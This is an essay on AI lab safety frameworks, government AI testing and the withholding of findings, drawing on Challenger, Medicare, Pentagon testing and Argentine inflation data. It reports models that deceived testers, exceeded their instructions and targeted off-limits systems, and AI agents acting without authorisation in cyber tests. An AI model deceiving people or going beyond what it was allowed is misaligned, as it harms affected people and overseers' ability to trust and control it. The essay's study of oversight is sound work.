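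Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 14 May 2025, describes itself as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That version also narrowed the security rules for the company's next level of risk, which no longer required protecting a model from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied those rules. Anthropic had relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, when it already stood to benefit from a weaker one. The change may still have been sensible, because very few companies can stop a skilled employee who is determined to steal something.

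Version 3.0, which followed in February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Time magazine reported that Anthropic no longer promised to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, and would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. An appendix deals with commitments related to competitors, but the 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In exchange for the weaker promise, the new policy added published safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review. By 8 July it had reached version 3.4.

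OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, under which the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

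There is a real argument for the clause, because strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model that has none. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to satisfy the worse the rival behaves. If a third company released a model with almost no protection, OpenAI could truthfully say that weakening its own safeguards added little danger, and so could every other lab with a similar clause. The main limit would then be the requirement to keep safeguards above the level set by the most careless company.

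The labs have a good reason to revise their frameworks, because they wrote the early thresholds before they knew how to measure them. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework does not define "many", and the company's decision rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A company under pressure could therefore judge that a model falls below such a vague threshold without revising the framework.

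*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is right, but GovAI also worries that other labs will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A lab could reduce both problems by publishing the next model's results under both the old and new rules, and by refusing to change a threshold once testing has begun. Banning revisions would be a mistake because an outdated method can also be convenient, as when Argentina's government postponed an updated price index in early 2026.

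### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's framework faced its first serious test in August 2026, when the company told reporters that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines that threshold in nearly the same words as the 2025 framework. The company therefore kept its threshold and admitted that its model had crossed it, despite the commercial cost.

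The 2025 framework's weak point was its plan for models that crossed the threshold. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not specify any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model got that far. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the rules in mid-August. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient four days later.

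Some of the evidence for that decision is impressive. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a trap modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have delayed the launch if Astra had refused only 85% of the requests.

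Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for its legal duties. It acknowledges that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. There may be good legal reasons for this, but a company with two definitions should state which one it is using before it knows whether a model meets both.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The overnight forecast was well below freezing, and cold stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), more hot gas had leaked past the first seal than on any other flight. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

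NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the data did not prove that cold was to blame. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During it, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then withdrew its objection. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

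Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that NASA normally expected contractors to prove that a launch was safe. That night, he said, the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they could not do it with their charts, which showed only flights on which the rings had been damaged. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Nobody at the meeting had made that comparison. Because the engineers had to prove danger, the gap in their analysis became a reason to launch, when it would normally have been a reason to wait.

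The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, asked NASA staff how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

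Feynman also found that the standards in preflight reviews tended to loosen gradually. Managers treated each safe return as evidence that damaged O-rings were acceptable, and he compared this to Russian roulette. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he leaves open whether the agency had intentionally misled the public or merely lacked common sense.

After years of studying NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed the rules on the night of 27 January and had not deliberately done wrong. Engineers and managers had been accepting O-ring damage for years, each time with an analysis that seemed to show a safe margin, until they no longer saw the damage as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had helped to approve the earlier flights, so that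 night they had to explain why the same damage was now too dangerous. Vaughan accepted that NASA was under pressure over money and schedules, but argued that this pressure affected decisions without anyone needing to make a cynical choice, because it had become part of how everyone there judged risk.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the meeting itself. Her evidence that the accepted standard had slipped is strong, and it shows why honest people could find the engineers' case weak. But if the managers had just been applying NASA's normal demand for hard data, they would have demanded the same of a contractor that wanted to launch in record cold. Boisjoly's testimony suggests that they asked for hard data only because the advice was to wait. Schedule pressure probably decided the outcome that evening, even if the people in the meeting did not notice it.

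AI labs could lower their standards in the same way. Each release that passes without a disaster makes it easier to accept the same warning sign in the next model, even if that model is far more capable. A written threshold helps only if the staff who apply it would notice themselves interpreting it more generously.

### "No evidence" and "cannot rule out"

The wording of a system card determines who bears the burden of proof. A lab that reports "no evidence" of danger leaves critics to find some, but if it writes "we can rule out" the danger, it has accepted the burden of showing that the danger is absent.

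Suppose 20 novices try a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help and all of them fail. The lab can accurately report that it found no evidence of danger, but at the usual 95% confidence level the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. At the same confidence level, the lab could rule out a rate above 1% only if about 300 novices tried and all failed. OpenAI's 2025 framework also notes that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

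Labs have sometimes chosen the stricter standard to their own disadvantage. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier because it could not clearly rule out the danger. The following summer, OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement on Astra led to a delay. In all three cases the company treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, which is the opposite of what happened at NASA.

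But a lab can keep the demanding phrase while relying on weaker evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had done so well on most automated tests of AI research that those tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the next threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They were well placed to judge because they used the model every day, but they also worked for the company that wanted to sell it. The survey would have been better if it had included people outside Anthropic and if the company had announced in advance how many worried answers would change the decision.

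### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was under strong pressure to keep releasing models in the autumn of 2026. It and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Anthropic had insisted in August that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

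On 28 September, after a Wall Street Journal report earlier that day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

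This is good evidence that a lab's own testers can stop a launch. It is less clear whether OpenAI applied a standard it had set in advance or whether managers judged the results too bad after seeing them.

There is some evidence that OpenAI set a standard in advance. By 1 September it had reported strengthening the alignment thresholds for its training, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment test that could block a model from internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra came several weeks later, so OpenAI had at least a procedure before it had the final results. The 2025 framework also gave deception as a reason to doubt a model's safety, but its standard was "sufficiently minimal indications" of such behaviour, which leaves whoever reads the results to decide the level.

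OpenAI has not published the scores that GPT-6.1 Astra received or the scores it needed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced training runs, but said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. The standard may have been the previous model, which OpenAI had called its "most aligned model to date" four weeks earlier. If so, the standard would fall whenever a worse model was approved.

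The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had chosen the tests beforehand and used its discretion to decide how bad a result it would accept. Circumstances made caution easier. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers had a strong model to use in the meantime. Companies would also hesitate to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face break-in would have been very damaging. The same managers might decide differently if a rival had just overtaken them and they had no recent model to sell.

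OpenAI could settle much of the question without revealing how its tests work. Before testing its next model, it could give an outside body a sealed, dated document listing the tests, the pass marks and the number of attempts allowed. After the decision, that body could confirm whether OpenAI had followed the document. OpenAI could still be stricter or more lenient than the document, but it would have to explain why. The outside body would also need to repeat some of the tests, because a pass mark set in advance does not guarantee honest measurements. The auditors in Gujarat reported false readings just below a limit fixed by law.

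## Findings withheld, delayed or reworded

A pass mark set in advance does not help readers who never see the result. Withholding a finding is easier than falsifying it, which requires somebody to write something untrue and colleagues who know better to keep quiet. The official who controls publication can withhold a finding by doing nothing, even if the analysts are honest and everything published is accurate.

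Withholding reports can give readers a false picture even when each published report gives the conclusion its analysts reached, and so is not distorted in the strict sense. Suppose a government tester examines ten models and finds serious problems in four. It publishes all six reassuring reports but only two of the alarming ones, because the other two contain sensitive details. Readers who count the published reports will find serious problems in two of eight models, or 25%, although the true share is 40%.

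### The Medicare estimate

In 2003 Congress was debating whether Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, should pay for prescription drugs. The Congressional Budget Office, which works out the cost of bills for legislators, estimated that the change would cost $395 billion over ten years. Several conservative Republicans had said they would oppose anything above $400 billion. Richard Foster, Medicare's chief actuary, was getting much higher figures. In June his office estimated that one version of the bill would cost $551 billion.

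Thomas Scully, the political appointee who ran Medicare, stopped Foster from giving his estimates to legislators who asked for them. Foster later told a House committee that Scully had threatened to fire him. The House passed the final bill in November by 220 votes to 215, after its leaders held the vote open for almost three hours. Less than two months after President Bush signed it, the administration said it expected the law to cost $534 billion.

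The budget office believed its own estimate, and nobody had falsified a number. Foster's estimate was higher partly because he expected more people to enrol. Legislators needed both because they could have used the gap between two competent estimates to judge how uncertain the cost was. The drug benefit eventually cost far less than either estimate, so Congress had seen the more accurate one. Scully could not have known this at the time, so it does not excuse him.

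Scully denied threatening to fire Foster. The health department's inspector general concluded in July 2004 that Scully had made the threat, but that he had committed no crime and had the authority to decide what Foster sent to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, disagreed in September. Spending laws barred agencies from paying any official who prevented a federal employee from communicating with Congress, so the office told the department to recover part of Scully's salary. Scully had already left for the private sector, and the department refused to recover the money.

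Throughout the dispute, Foster was protected by a 1997 law that allowed the government to dismiss the chief actuary only for cause. But the law left unclear whether disobeying Scully would count as cause, and a court would have settled the question long after the vote. Foster kept his post for another nine years. In 2010 he published estimates of President Obama's health law that the administration disliked. By then, any official who tried to silence him would immediately have been compared to Scully, and that probably protected Foster better than the law had.

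### The Pentagon's weapons testers

In the early 1980s the US armed services tested their own weapons, and the results passed through officials who wanted to buy the weapons. Members of Congress from both parties suspected that the tests were too easy and the reports too favorable. In 1983 Congress created an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The director reports directly to the defense secretary and sends Congress a report every year. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must state whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon would work in combat.

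The Pentagon had opposed the idea and left the post empty until 1985. That August the defense secretary cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the army had spent about $1.8 billion, after the gun performed badly in tests overseen by the new office. The office cannot cancel a weapon itself, so its influence depends on who reads its findings. For decades, its readers included journalists and the public. In its annual reports, the office warned that the navy's Littoral Combat Ship was unlikely to survive in combat, and in early 2021 it reported 871 unresolved faults in the F-35 fighter.

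Starting with its report for 2021, the office prepared a fuller version for officials and Congress and a less detailed one for the public. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would save $300 million a year and remove duplicated work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, Defense News, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the office had pulled every public report from its website, although the law requires it to post its annual reports online.

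Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, protested that the public reports help to ensure that the military fixes faults before they kill service members. The office had always been able to put details that would help an enemy, such as a missile's weakness, in a classified annex. Security concerns also do not explain why it removed reports that anyone could have downloaded years ago.

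An agency can also publish its measurements without explaining what they mean. *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* (Mulkey, August 2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency was still releasing data on air pollution, but that the latest release lacked the estimates of cancer risk. A chemist could work out some of the missing figures, but most people who live near a factory could not.

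### CAISSI since 2025

CAISSI, the AI testing centre at the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, has weaker legal foundations than the weapons-testing office. No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but does not include a duty to publish.

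In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The reasonable objection to putting someone from one lab in charge of testing its rivals applied equally when he was hired. Burns had no time to produce a finding, so his removal is weak evidence of pressure on the centre's conclusions. But it showed his successor, Chris Fall, how easily the White House could replace a director.

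On 5 May Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about those agreements from its website without explanation. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

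Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which rests on unnamed sources. In that account, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, which was supposed to be a pause while the government put the new order into effect. It came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue testing and share its results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

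The centre kept publishing some work, although *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says that it stopped making its research public. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, and six days later it released a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The news list on NIST's website also includes an item on a third Chinese model, released in August, and two guidance documents on how to test AI and prepare for incidents. The list has had no item devoted to an American model since June.

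That gap predates the June instruction. In late 2024, under its original name, the centre published tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI that it had run jointly with its British counterpart. All the model evaluations NIST has listed since the centre was first renamed, in June 2025, are of Chinese systems. Findings about American models can still come out in the developer's system card, but Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none.

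Assessments of Chinese models do include some information about American models, for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off, and the two best models tested earlier had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The assessment opens with the finding that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models. The same figures would support opening with the finding that American models can usually take over a small, poorly defended network on their own. The emphasis on Kimi K3 is legitimate because the assessment was about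 that model, but nobody has published a companion report that leads with the American results.

Findings on censorship have also disappeared from the evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from late 2025, and the centre's study of DeepSeek's models that September both reported how far the models censored their answers. The two assessments of July 2026 announced no such findings. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained to the commerce secretary in August that this ignored Trump's AI plan, which told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber abilities, which explains why it included nothing on censorship. But security can't easily justify hiding whether a Chinese chatbot repeats its government's views, and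 neither can a wish to protect American companies, which would gain from the finding. There may have been some other motive for leaving the results out, or the centre may have had too few people to run the tests.

Khanna also asked why the White House had removed both directors. He wrote in one part of his letter that Fall "resigned" and in another that Fall was "ousted". SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that Fall stepped down in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

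Meanwhile the White House was taking more control. The Information, a technology news site, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described an informal reporting arrangement. Some critics worried that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others argued that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money.

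The centre needs money. Its budget this year is only about $15 million, even counting half of a two-year government loan, as Transformer does. A bill in the House would write the centre's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but a law that does not require publication would not change the June instruction.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. The Associated Press reported only that critics fear this, and neither Khanna nor the lawsuit described below alleges it. The documented complaints are about unpublished reports, topics that disappeared from reports, and changes of leadership. An alteration could have gone unnoticed, since few outsiders can repeat tests on unreleased models.

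The White House completed a voluntary AI testing framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, then sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments as defendants. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

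Some secrecy about the framework could be justified, for instance to stop developers from preparing their models for particular tests, but participating companies presumably know what they have agreed to. The case for withholding the list of participants or the legal basis seems much weaker, since it is unclear how either would help an attacker.

### The case for secrecy

Some findings about AI would be dangerous to publish. If a report shows that a particular model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, criminals learn which model to use, and foreign governments learn how far American developers have got and which abilities the testers have noticed. Removing the technical details only partly helps, because a rival still learns that something is possible without having to spend money finding out. Several harmless reports can also add up to a useful guide. A government can release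 a withheld finding at any time but can't undo publication, so when officials don't know how dangerous a finding is, waiting may well be the less harmful mistake.

Secrecy can improve the tests too. Developers who see the questions may train their models on them, even by accident, and later scores will mean little. CAISI also depends on labs sharing their unreleased models voluntarily. A company that expects an embarrassing report may stop doing so, and then the government would learn nothing it could act on, publicly or privately. The danger was also real in June 2026, when Anthropic had just spent weeks limiting access to Mythos so that selected organisations could look for weaknesses first.

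Supporters of publication accept much of this. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June that the government could not ignore the risk of adversaries stealing the technology or using it to disrupt American systems, and he welcomed the NSA's involvement. But he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on that work and the centre's reports had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

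The security argument is convincing for attack methods, test questions and unrepaired weaknesses, but much less so for a one-sentence conclusion. In July the centre announced that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and nobody can recall the copies, whereas an American lab that runs a model on its own servers can repair a weakness before the report comes out. If officials could safely publish that conclusion about GLM-5.2, they need a specific reason to keep a similar one about an American model secret. The Kimi K3 assessment had already published some of the American models' scores, which weakens one answer they could give, that these models are more capable and a description of their abilities would therefore be more useful to an attacker.

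Readers have to take a conclusion on trust if it comes without evidence. Classified reports would let legislators, who are outside the executive branch, see the evidence, but only if they read the reports. In 2002 every member of Congress could consult the classified estimate on Iraq's weapons, with its dissents and caveats, but reportedly only a handful of senators read all of it before the vote to authorize war. Legislators who do read a classified report cannot quote it in public, so they struggle to persuade anyone else. They would therefore also need a short unclassified summary. The testers should write it, because officials prepared the public paper on Iraq separately and left out the caveats.

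Delaying publication is often the better compromise. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it even if it hasn't been fixed. Because the deadline is set in advance, a company gains nothing by asking for more time. The pause imposed on CAISI had no set end date and was reportedly to last until the government had put an executive order into effect. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the cybersecurity agency helping to build the new process had lost a third of its staff, so the wait could be long.

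The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried a milder form of delay by combining two years of test results into general trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report reveals little about any one model, and it gives the public evidence that doesn't come from the labs. But a hospital or a minister can't use it to find out whether the model they are about to buy is one of the dangerous ones, and a model may be obsolete within a year. AISI has also published an account of an incident in its own cyber tests, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This suggests that a government tester can disclose an embarrassing incident of its own without explaining how to repeat it.

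### Who approves the wording

Officials can change what the public hears about a report without altering the report itself. When the American centre published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the announcement on NIST's website quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report showed clearly that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was far behind. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American models it compared them with, but the word "dominates" was Lutnick's, and many readers would have seen it before any test scores.

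Governments have much more formal control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write a long assessment and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and must agree on every sentence. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full assessment. This protects against false statements much better than against omissions, because a single determined government can hold up a sentence until the others agree to drop it.

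At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the charts might have affected negotiations over who should make cuts. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of his part of the summary. The deleted material remained in the full report, but that report is more than a thousand pages long, and the summary is meant for people who won't read it.

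Line-by-line approval gives the text that remains unusual authority. A government that has agreed to a sentence on the causes of warming can't easily dismiss it at the next negotiation as the opinion of a few scientists. This may have been worth the omissions for climate change, because the central findings stayed in and nearly every country accepted them.

The independent experts who write the International AI Safety Report have full discretion over its content, so no government can delete a sentence about its own companies. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies comments on drafts. A government can decline to endorse the report, as the United States did with the second edition in February 2026.

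For AI, it is better that writers control the text. The leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so line-by-line approval would give a veto to the two governments with the most to lose from unfavourable findings. Such approval is less risky in climate science, where decades of open measurements limit what governments can hide by editing a summary. The AI report's writers still face indirect pressure, since its secretariat sits inside UK AISI and they may want governments to keep supporting the report. They also rely mainly on published evidence, so control over the wording does not let them include test results that a lab or agency has withheld.

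### Release dates and early access

Statistical offices limit this kind of interference by announcing publication dates long in advance. US agencies publish a yearly calendar for their main economic figures, and officials outside the agency are not supposed to comment until some time after the release. The calendar stops a government from holding back a bad number until after an election or bringing a good one forward. It works less well against early hints. In June 2018 President Trump, who had received the monthly jobs figures the evening before, tweeted about an hour before their release that he was looking forward to seeing them. Traders correctly guessed that the figures were good.

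Britain has gone further by restricting who sees the figures early. Ministers used to receive some statistics several days ahead. Rules introduced in 2008 cut this to 24 hours, and in July 2017 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended routine early access to its own figures. Ministers had argued that they needed the time to prepare answers, but critics replied that they used it to prepare a favourable interpretation, which reached journalists together with the numbers. Under the British code, ministers must also keep their comments separate from the statistical release, so a statement like Lutnick's could not have appeared in it.

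The best evidence on the British change concerns leaks. The economists Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe found signs that some traders had known British figures before their release, and that these signs disappeared after the ONS ended early access. That is good evidence that the change stopped leaks, but it does not show that ministers had previously altered any figures, or that the public now gets a fairer account of them. A day of early access was also too short to redo a statistical series, whereas officials could ask for changes to a test report for months if nobody expected it on a particular date.

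Neither rule currently covers AI evaluations, and a fixed monthly date would suit them badly because labs release models when they are ready. The deadline could instead depend on each model's release date. CAISI could commit to publishing, within 30 days of the public release of any model it has tested, either its main conclusions or a notice that it is withholding them for security reasons until a stated date. The notice would give an attacker almost no useful information, and it would let Congress compare how often the centre withholds reports on American and Chinese models.

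Officials who see a draft early should have to record the changes they request, and the testers should decide which to accept. A security reviewer could still remove a dangerous detail, but would have to mark the cut. Even a legal duty to publish can fail, as the disappearance of the Pentagon's weapons reports showed. Warren and Norcross could name the missing documents because the office had published them every year, but nobody outside the government has a full list of the models CAISI has tested.

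## A second measurement that the pressured party does not control

Publication deadlines do not stop an agency from publishing false figures. Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, announced an inflation rate every month during the years when the government was distorting it. Outsiders could prove the distortion only by measuring prices themselves, and the government punished some of those within its jurisdiction who did.

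### The takeover of INDEC

Annual inflation in Argentina rose above 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. In January 2007, nine months before a presidential election, Néstor Kirchner's government took control of INDEC and removed the staff responsible for the consumer price index. Their director, Graciela Bevacqua, says she lost her job for refusing orders to manipulate the data. In GlobalCapital's 2011 report *ARGENTINA*, she said one official justified the interference as a way to pay less to holders of inflation-linked bonds, but she thinks the election mattered more. Kirchner's wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, won it and governed until 2015.

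By early 2011 the official annual inflation rate was 10%, while most private estimates were between 20% and 30%. That February Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of commerce, sent letters to more than half a dozen economic consultancies, giving them 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines under a law against misleading advertising. INDEC, the office accused of publishing false figures, reviewed the replies. Bevacqua, who now ran her own price index, and another economist who had answered the letter were each fined about 500,000 pesos (roughly $125,000 at the time). In March one consultancy stopped publishing its estimates, citing "unjust persecution". An appeals court eventually threw out Moreno's fines, according to MercoPress, but by then most of the firms had given in. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, took over announcing an average of the private estimates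 each month.

In 2009, the government had also asked five public universities to review INDEC. They finished in July 2010, but the government did not publish their report. GlobalCapital found that four of the five withheld their conclusions because they depended on state money and feared retribution. The University of Buenos Aires, which had more autonomy, published its part online. It called the price index untrustworthy and noted that INDEC's own figures showed wages rising 80% in three years and prices only 28%.

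### Prices from supermarket websites

Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist working in the United States, found a way to measure prices without Moreno being able to stop him. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) describes the method and tests it on five countries.

Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software visited the website of a large supermarket in each country and recorded the price of every product for sale. This is simple to automate because the code that marks a price on a web page rarely changes when the price does. The supermarkets averaged 20,752 products each. In Argentina, the "milk" category had 781, counting each brand and size separately.

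Cavallo then calculated how much prices in each category had changed since the day before. For a category with *n* products, he multiplied together the ratios of today's price to yesterday's and took the *n*th root:

average change = [(p₁ today ÷ p₁ yesterday) × … × (pₙ today ÷ pₙ yesterday)]^(1/n)

For example, if the price of one carton of milk rises by 2% in a day and the price of another stays the same, the milk index rises by about 1%. Multiplying these daily changes together shows how milk prices moved over several years.

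Cavallo combined the categories using the weights from the official consumer price index. If INDEC assumed that households spent twice as much on meat as on milk, he did too. He compared the result with the official figures only for food, drink and household goods, because supermarket prices do not cover things like bus fares and rent. These categories made up almost half of Argentina's index. Because both sets of figures used the same weights and categories, the government could not blame a gap between them on different assumptions about what Argentines buy.

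| Average annual inflation | Online prices | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |

The two averages were also nearly the same in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, online prices more than doubled over the period, while the official index rose by 35%. The gap also affected the poverty rate. INDEC put it at 9.9% of the population in early 2011, but it would have been 25.9% using Cavallo's food prices.

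### Why the other four countries matter

The Argentine gap alone would not have shown which figure was wrong. Cavallo's data came from one shop in one city and did not adjust for changes in quality, and INDEC's defenders could have blamed the gap on any of these faults. But the data from Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela had the same faults, and there the method's results matched the official figures. The Venezuelan comparison is especially useful because inflation was higher there than in Argentina, which rules out the idea that online prices exaggerate inflation whenever it is high.

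The timing of price changes is further evidence. If a shop is unrepresentative, its prices should rise a little earlier or later than the national index, as they often did at the Brazilian supermarket, which had only 15% of its market. But in Argentina the online and official series sped up and slowed down together, more closely from month to month than in any of the other countries, and only the size of the increases differed.

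Data from the four countries could not rule out that the Argentine supermarket was unusual, so Cavallo checked that separately. Prices at a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, also rose much faster than INDEC reported. So did the prices of the 597 products that had been under government price controls at some point. He then priced the short list of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, and found that its cost had risen by 91%, while INDEC reported 31%. For the official index to be right, the first supermarket's website would have had to become about 50% more expensive than ordinary shops in three and a half years (2.00 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.48), without its customers going elsewhere.

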